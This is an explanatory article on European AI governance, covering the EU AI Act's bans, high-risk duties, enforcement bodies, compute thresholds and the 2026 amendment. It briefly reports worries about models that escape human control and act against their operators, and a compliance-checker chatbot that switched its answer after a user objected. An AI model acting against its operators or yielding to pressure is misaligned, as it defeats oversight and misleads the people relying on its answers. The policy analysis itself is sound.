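# Government-led AI safety frameworks and the European approach to AI governance

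## What an AI safety framework is, and who makes the rules in Europe

An AI safety framework is a set of rules, tests and responsibilities meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Governments write some of these frameworks into law, and AI companies publish others about their own products. When the European Union adopted its binding rules, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in 2024, most other regulators were still issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. Its duties fall mainly on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, which use one in their own work. A bank that screens job applicants with a software company's tool is a deployer.

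### What "safety" covers

The word "safety" covers problems that have little in common. Even without an advanced model, a program that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims can be wrong, or wrong more often about some groups of people than others. These errors are hard to catch because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result, so a rejected applicant may never learn whether they were treated unfairly.

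In misuse, the system works as intended but its user means harm. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, says powerful models could enable large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It also lists models that "escape human control". The worry there is that a capable system could act against its operators' wishes and they could not readily stop it.

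The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Probability is easier to estimate for some harms than for others. Hiring software makes frequent errors that each hurt one person, and an auditor can count them. An attack planned with a model's help might never happen or might kill thousands, and there is little past experience for estimating the odds. So regulators tend to assess everyday systems on the job they do, and the most capable models on what they are capable of.

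The Act calls the large-scale kind of harm "systemic risk". It comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their products, so one flaw in a model may spread through all of those products. Scholars sometimes use the term more broadly. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) adopts a scheme in which systemic risk also includes the concentration of power in a few wealthy companies.

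### The instruments, from pledges to bans

Governments and companies can choose from about a dozen kinds of instrument. The AI Act alone combines most of them, as accounts from the European Commission and the Brussels news service Agence Europe show.

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids a practice outright | The AI Act forbids social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits |
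| Product-safety rule | A product must meet set requirements before sale | Providers of CV-sorting software will have to show that it meets requirements on data quality and human oversight |
| Disclosure duty | A company must tell users or the public something | Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine |
| Incident reporting | A company must tell an authority when something goes wrong | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |
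| Government testing | Public experts examine a model themselves | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day |
| Release control | An authority blocks, delays or reverses a release | Authorities can take a high-risk system that breaks the rules off the EU market |
| Liability | An injured person can claim compensation | A patient sues the maker of faulty diagnostic software |
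| Treaty | States bind themselves to common rules | The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 |
| Standard | A technical body writes a detailed specification | European standards bodies are drafting one on risk management for AI |
| Code of practice | Experts and companies set out a way to meet a legal duty | The Code of Practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025 |
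| Voluntary pledge | A company makes a promise that no law requires | More than 230 companies have promised, in the EU's AI Pact, to start early on some of the Act's requirements |

These instruments range from self-regulation to direct regulation, depending on who writes the rules and who enforces them. In self-regulation, companies do both. Examples include voluntary pledges and company safety frameworks, the documents in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Legislators write the rules in direct regulation, and a public authority punishes whoever breaks them. Bans and mandatory incident reports are clear examples.

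Co-regulation lies between them. The law sets a duty, and companies help to write the detail of how to meet it, usually alongside academics and civil society groups. Standards and codes of practice work this way. (Government testing can fall anywhere on the line, depending on whether a company is free to refuse. A treaty binds states, so its effect on companies depends on what each state then does at home.)

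The case for co-regulation is that technical details go out of date quickly and engineers understand them better than members of parliament do. The European Commission defends the Act's design on this ground, saying that standards and codes can adapt to new uses and technical solutions. One concern is that decisions about how much human oversight is enough, or how much error a system may make, can be political even when they look technical, and a company that helps draft them has a stake in the outcome. Gstrein and colleagues list democratic legitimacy among the questions the Act leaves open.

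### Who makes and enforces EU law

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, and people can rely on it in their national courts, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A directive sets a goal, and each country passes its own law to reach it. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of the directive on single-use plastics, which leaves countries to devise their own laws on plates, straws and cups.

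According to its opening paragraphs, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act is a regulation because some member states had already begun to explore their own AI rules, and diverging national laws could have split the EU's single market. The same paragraphs bar member states from restricting AI systems further unless the Act explicitly allows it. The Act is therefore a law about trade as well as safety, since a company that complies can sell in all 27 member states.

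Three institutions make such a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each amend it and must then agree on one text. Negotiators from all three settle the differences in meetings called trilogues. The similarly named European Council is a separate body in which national leaders set the EU's general political direction.

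Enforcement is split between the Commission and national authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, calls this arrangement a hybrid. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Office can evaluate a model, demand information and corrective measures from its provider, and impose sanctions. National market surveillance authorities oversee most other AI systems. They check products already on sale and can request documents, evaluate systems and issue fines.

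Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries. The other 19 may still have had authorities at work, but companies and citizens there could not use the list to find the right office. The missing entries also support a concern Marcelin mentions, that countries will enforce the same law unevenly.

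Other bodies advise, including the AI Board and the Scientific Panel, neither of which can impose fines. The Board has one representative per member state, one of whom chairs it. Under *Article 65* in the European Commission's consolidated legal text, the AI Office prepares the Board's agenda and attends without a vote. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts on two-year terms, whose appointment the Commission announced in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They must be independent of AI providers and can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, according to the law firm CMS's *EU AI Act* guide. An Advisory Forum adds people from industry, civil society and universities.

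The Council of Europe is an international organisation separate from the EU. Founded in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it is based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and is home to the European Court of Human Rights, according to its own guide to commonly confused names. Its members include all 27 EU countries and others such as Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. It works largely through treaties and has no equivalent of the European Commission that could fine an AI company.

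### The product-safety model behind the AI Act

Much of the AI Act follows a method the EU developed for physical goods. Early European product laws spelled out the technical details themselves. *The Blue Guide*, a Commission slide presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), dates the change to 1985, when the "New Approach" limited the law to essential requirements and moved the details into standards. A 2008 reform added common rules on who may test products and how authorities police the market. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page now lists the AI Act among the laws built on this template, along with those on toys, lifts, fireworks and medical devices.

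The AI Act allows high-risk AI systems, classed as such because of their use or their role in a regulated product, only under strict duties. It sets out these duties in general terms, for instance that people must be able to oversee the system. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn the requirements into technical specifications. Their joint committee draws experts from industry, academia and wider society. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the specifications, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if it matches the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the text the full legal effect of a harmonised standard.

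That effect is a "presumption of conformity". If a provider follows the standard, authorities must treat the system as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* guide explains that providers may ignore the standard, but then they carry the burden of proof themselves. For a small firm, that may be expensive enough to make the standard effectively compulsory. A company can also use a code of practice to show compliance, but only harmonised standards give the presumption of conformity.

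Before an AI system is sold, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the requirements. Depending on the type of system, either the provider or an outside testing organisation, known as a notified body, does the assessment. The provider then puts the CE mark on the product. Legally, the mark is the provider's own statement that the product conforms, though shoppers may take it for a government seal of approval. Market surveillance authorities look for false statements afterwards.

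An evaluation described on the European Commission's page found that the 2008 product safety framework was effective but needed to keep up with digitalisation and complex supply chains. The framework is also harder to apply to software for hiring or credit scoring, because the harm is often discrimination, which is more difficult to specify than the breaking strength of a lift cable. Civil society groups and some academics raised a related objection, that the proposed AI Act neglected fundamental rights. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final Act as a hybrid of mostly product safety and some rights protection, which comes chiefly from the bans.

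A more immediate problem is that CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for the AI standards. The law leaves its detail to these standards, so it is difficult to apply without them, because companies and inspectors do not know exactly what it requires them to build or check.

### Training compute as a yardstick

Product-safety law also assumes that a product has a purpose. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it for, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The EU therefore added a different criterion for these models, training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

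The computation used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, with numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten. The Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A data centre performing 10^18 operations every second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach it. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS usually means operations *per second*, a speed. Reporters confuse the two. In 2023, for example, Agence Europe described the threshold as a measure of computing speed.

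The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The European Commission estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models gives a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, or images or video from text.

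Compute is useful as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, when the model cannot yet be tested. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, exempt one above it that is not among the most advanced, or change the threshold.

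### From ethics guidelines to law, 2018 to 2024

Europe began with advisory ethics guidelines. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent group of experts on AI, which published a draft that December. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019. It called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements with a checklist for developers. Commercial hopes were part of the effort from the start. The news report *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the Commission, as saying that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe".

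The 2019 guidelines were not binding, but the risk managers' federation FERMA said at the time that they could shape later EU legislation. They went on to shape the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. Human oversight, robustness and transparency, all among the guidelines' seven requirements, became legal duties for high-risk systems under the Act.

That proposal sorted AI systems by their use and did not cover the large models that developers can adapt to almost any use. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the idea predated the public excitement. ChatGPT made the issue more urgent. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted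 a negotiating position with a separate layer of duties for these large models, then often called foundation models, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* history.

The hardest argument of the trilogues was over self-regulation. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, while the Parliament wanted binding rules. Negotiators settled this during the first 22 hours of a session that began on 6 December 2023. According to Agence Europe, the Parliament's approach largely won, with the duties staying in the law and the codes kept as an aid to meeting them. National governments prevailed on the final day, winning exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in certain serious cases. Negotiators reached the deal shortly before midnight on 8 December.

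The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans were due to apply from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in 2026 and 2027.

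## The EU AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a handful of uses. High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict requirements. The 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Chatbots, image generators and a few other systems are subject to disclosure rules. Other systems, such as spam filters, have no specific requirements, though companies have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever their use.

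The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

### The original bans

Article 5, which lists the banned practices, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission now counts nine bans. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. The other eight date from 2024, and most are narrower than their titles.

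| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | The technique must distort their behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | The same test of harm applies |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
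| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping counts |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | The ban covers a fixed list of traits |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Police may use it in three situations |

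The Act bans emotion recognition software only in workplaces and schools. A shop, for example, may use it to guess its customers' moods, but the software counts as high-risk.

The three police exceptions cover searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, responding to threats of terrorism or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that allows such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searching recorded footage after the event, but the Act classifies this use as high-risk.

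### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the online text of the classification rules, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under the first, which is based on product law, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI that helps to steer a surgical robot is a typical example. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the annex, and the AI requirements apply to them through their own sectors' rules.

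The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Only the specific uses named under each heading count. For instance, software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not.

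A provider can also argue that its system is on the list but harmless. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
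- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating the files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to authorities on request.

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on these rules, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for public comment in July. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, points out that even the final version will not be binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

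### Disclosure duties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes, tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them, and disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The last duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

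The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 set a fairly demanding standard. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a notice in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. No single marking technique is likely to meet all the criteria for generated content, so providers will have to combine several, such as visible labels and metadata.

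### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Articles 9 to 15 follow roughly the order in which an engineer would meet the problems.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it can justify what remains as acceptable. It tests the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The difficult part is deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act gives no number. The European standards bodies have drafted a risk management standard, prEN 18228, which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that they completed the draft in December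 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test the system must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases and correct them. A provider cannot easily tell whether its system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, which is strictly protected under data-protection law. The Act therefore lets providers process such sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, allows this only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, nobody outside the provider receives the sensitive data, and the provider deletes it once the bias has been corrected.

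Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before sale, detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. Under Article 12, the system must log events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, where it tends to fail and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Deployers can hardly supervise the system without this information.

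Article 14 covers that supervision. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because a machine gave it. Human oversight may be the hardest duty to check, because an inspector can confirm that an override button exists, but that is little evidence that a tired recruiter ever presses it.

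Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against errors and attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data.

### Checks before and after sale

The system then goes through a conformity assessment. For AI in a regulated product, this is part of the check the product already needs, so the body that examines a medical device may also examine its AI. For Annex III uses, the provider nearly always does the assessment itself. It verifies its own quality management system and documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark. Among these uses, only biometric systems can involve an outside assessor, and even their providers can often avoid one by following harmonised standards.

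Most Annex III systems are also listed in the EU database. Anyone can read the entries, except those on policing and migration, which only authorities can see.

After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and correct problems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, which is meant to detect risks early. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, and sooner for deaths or widespread harm. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so a system that discriminates unlawfully can trigger a report even if nobody is physically harmed.

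### An example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants by suitability, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview.

Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the program. The software company can't claim an exemption on the ground that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's final choice, because the program profiles candidates, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and gives performance at work as an example. Ranking people by their likely performance fits that definition. Some hiring software can still fall outside the high-risk tier. Paul, Weiss notes that the draft guidelines exclude administrative recruitment tools that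 neither limit access to jobs nor cause discrimination, which might cover a program that only finds a free slot for an interview.

The software company is the provider and has the longer list of duties. Suppose it trained the program on ten years of hiring decisions in which most of the people hired were men. The company should identify the risk that the program favors men in its risk assessment and measure the effect in its data checks. It then corrects the bias, states the remaining error rates in the instructions and lets recruiters see and overrule the ranking. It assesses its own compliance, signs the declaration, registers the product and continues to monitor the results. If it added a feature that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews, the product could fall under one of the Act's bans.

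As the deployer, the supermarket chain must follow the program's instructions for use, have trained people with real authority oversee the program, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it sees signs of a serious risk, it must stop using the program and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program to rank them. If it rejects an applicant based on the ranking, the applicant can ask it to explain what part the program played in the decision.

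The national market surveillance authority can inspect both companies. It can demand the documentation and the training data, and also the source code if it cannot otherwise establish whether the system complies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality authority, can obtain the same documents through the market surveillance authority. If the software company, or another firm in its group, also developed the general-purpose model the system is built on, the AI Office supervises the software company instead, while the national authority still supervises the supermarket chain.

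Article 99 sets the maximum fines.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the main duties of providers or deployers of high-risk systems, or the Article 50 duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the software company had a turnover of €1 billion, it could be fined up to €30 million for skipping the bias checks. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000 for the same failure. In setting the fine, authorities must weigh how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. The applicant receives none of the money. To get compensation, she would have to sue under another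 law, such as anti-discrimination law.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system could affect people's rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the requirement covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for almost every use in Annex III. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket chain in the example is therefore exempt, but a city council that bought the same program would have to do the assessment, even though the harm to a rejected applicant is the same.

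The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed and how people will supervise the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* also lists the measures the deployer will take if those harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, but has to update the information when circumstances change. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and the article doesn't require it to wait for approval.

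On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), following the structure of Article 27. An explanatory notice sets out who must do an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Office invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The final version will be compulsory and also available as an online tool. The duty to do an assessment starts on 2 December 2027.

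The usefulness of an assessment depends heavily on the template's questions, because Article 27 lists topics to cover but sets no level of harm at which a deployer must stop. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked the Commission to consult the public properly on the template and to publish guidance on how to do an assessment. The draft, notice and consultation at least partly meet that request. Article 99 does not include Article 27 among the duties for which it sets a maximum fine of €15 million, so the penalty for skipping an assessment will depend largely on national law.

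### Objections to the design

Sorting systems by intended use works poorly for a general chatbot, which can both rank CVs and write advertisements. If the supermarket chain pasted job applications into such a chatbot and asked for the best ten, the chatbot's maker could say it never intended that use.

Article 25 deals with this by treating a company as the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The company must then meet all the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Paul, Weiss warns that this can happen to a business that configures a general-purpose model for an Annex III use. The business would then have to answer for training data it had never seen. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer could leave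 the customer without the help it needs to comply.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules with a blanket clause in its terms of service if its marketing or technical examples make high-risk uses feasible and foreseeable, Paul, Weiss reports. The provider must exclude those uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" across all its materials. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, classification under the draft depends on the combined system, so a provider cannot split a hiring agent into harmless-looking parts and exempt each one.

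Most AI systems pose little or no risk, and sorting them by use spares their makers the cost of compliance, which is a good reason to keep the tiers. But this sorting does little about an employer who quietly uses a chatbot to choose whom to interview, because no registration or product file would lead an inspector to the practice.

The exemptions in Article 6(3) raise a different worry, because the company that benefits from one also decides whether it applies. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) stresses that AI can deeply affect people's rights when it helps decide who receives public benefits or asylum. FRA wants authorities to apply the exemptions narrowly and monitor their use, and the Commission to revise the rules if companies misuse them. It also argues for a broad definition of AI, because even simple systems can discriminate.

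The Act has some protection against misuse of the exemption. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which rules out many of the most harmful candidates. Providers must justify an exemption in writing, and exempted systems still appear in the EU database. The 2026 amendment made the database less useful for this purpose by removing the short summary of the provider's reasons from each entry. An outsider who doubts an exemption can see which condition the provider relied on, but must persuade an authority to ask for the reasons.

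The rules also leave a gap for older systems. A hiring tool already on sale when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its maker significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Self-assessment and the tools that promise to help

Critics also object that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. The Act's opening paragraphs defend this for an initial phase, saying that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks these systems pose. The argument has some merit, since an outside certificate for a hiring tool would mean little if the certifier did not know how to test for discrimination. But self-assessment makes enforcement depend more on inspections after sale, and member states have been slow to set up the authorities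 that carry them out.

It also assumes that providers can work out what the law requires of them. Many small firms have no lawyer who specialises in AI, and free online "compliance checkers" offer them guidance instead. One had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of such tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They found 45 in September 2025 and selected 12 to test, including one from the Commission itself. Most of the 12 were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as a model's documentation.

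The researchers wrote six test cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, a company that reads its workers' emotions and an email spam filter. They ran all six through the eight questionnaire tools, which produced 48 reports. Separately, they checked which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the bans, and ten covered high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and only three each covered the impact assessment and registration duties. None of the six questionnaires that adapt their questions to the user's answers, including the Commission's, covered any of Articles 9 to 15. A provider of hiring software could thus learn that its product is high-risk but almost nothing about what to do next. Tao and colleagues note that a tool built only to classify may have served its purpose at that point, but the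 user may not realise that most of the work remains.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word such as "may", against roughly 13% to 23% in the largely scientific text collections used for comparison. Scientific prose is a loose comparison, and some hedging is right in legal advice because the answer can depend on facts the tool does not have. The bigger problem is that the reports rarely separated doubt about the user's facts from doubt about the law. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty, so users learned what the law requires more often than how to comply.

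Some answers were wrong. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. One chatbot tool wrongly classed a system as banned when running on the older model GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a provider looking for a lighter classification could push in the same way. The researchers found no tool among the 12 that checked whether a user's answers made sense before giving a result, so a provider that misunderstands a term such as "biometric identification" can end up in the wrong tier without warning.

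## The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of high-risk systems more time to work out what the law requires of them. Their duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days before that date and moved the start to December 2027. It also banned two more uses of AI, eased some duties for smaller firms and gave the AI Office more companies to supervise. The amendment is also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI; an omnibus is a single law that amends several others.

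### From movable dates to fixed ones

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Maria Niestadt of the European Parliament's research service describes the original plan in a March 2026 briefing. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, the high-risk duties would have started six months later for listed uses and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. If the tools never became available, the duties would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

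With the dates tied to the standards, a company could not know when to be ready. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, summarises an opinion on the proposal which warned that "moveable" timelines could undermine legal certainty and might affect the protection of fundamental rights. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, still wanted the dates tied to the standards because a fixed date can arrive before the standards do.

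National governments and the Parliament both wanted certainty, so they turned the two final deadlines into fixed dates. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees backed the Parliament's position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it on 26 March. Its members wanted predictability for companies, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

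Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq (2026) reports that they could not agree on Annex I, the list of product-safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which the law firm Garrigues describes as the very last minute. If it had been published two weeks later, the original duties would have begun to apply to hiring tools with no harmonised standards to follow.

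### What starts when

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
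| Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The amendment delays the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. It does not change the dates for the older bans or for the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines.

The postponement also widens the exemption for older systems, which lasts until their makers significantly change the design. Under the amendment, selling one unit before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without checking it for bias under the Act. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the program before August 2026 to qualify. Because software changes often, the exemption's effect will depend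 heavily on how large an update must be before authorities treat it as a significant change.

The amendment also moves industrial machinery to the part of Annex I that already covers cars and aircraft. The EU's machinery regulation will therefore govern the AI in a factory robot, and most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the overlapping duties.

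The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

### The new bans on sexual images

The Council and the Parliament added new bans in March 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people. The Commission's proposal had contained none. The amendment inserts two points into Article 5, and the Commission counts them together as the Act's ninth ban.

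One ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover nudes of unidentifiable people, or cartoons. The other ban covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Authorities can still handle abuse material in criminal proceedings, and testers can try to make a model produce it to check its safeguards, where national law recognises such a defence.

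An app designed to undress people in photographs is illegal outright, but a general image generator is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and scanning its output. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

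Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough today may not be in two years. Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because users may be able to remove the safeguards. Authorities must consider how a provider released its model when they judge whether it has done enough, but the amendment sets no numerical limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

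Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for criminal law. The ban mainly targets the companies that make the tools, which face the Act's highest fines.

### Marking, bias tests and smaller firms

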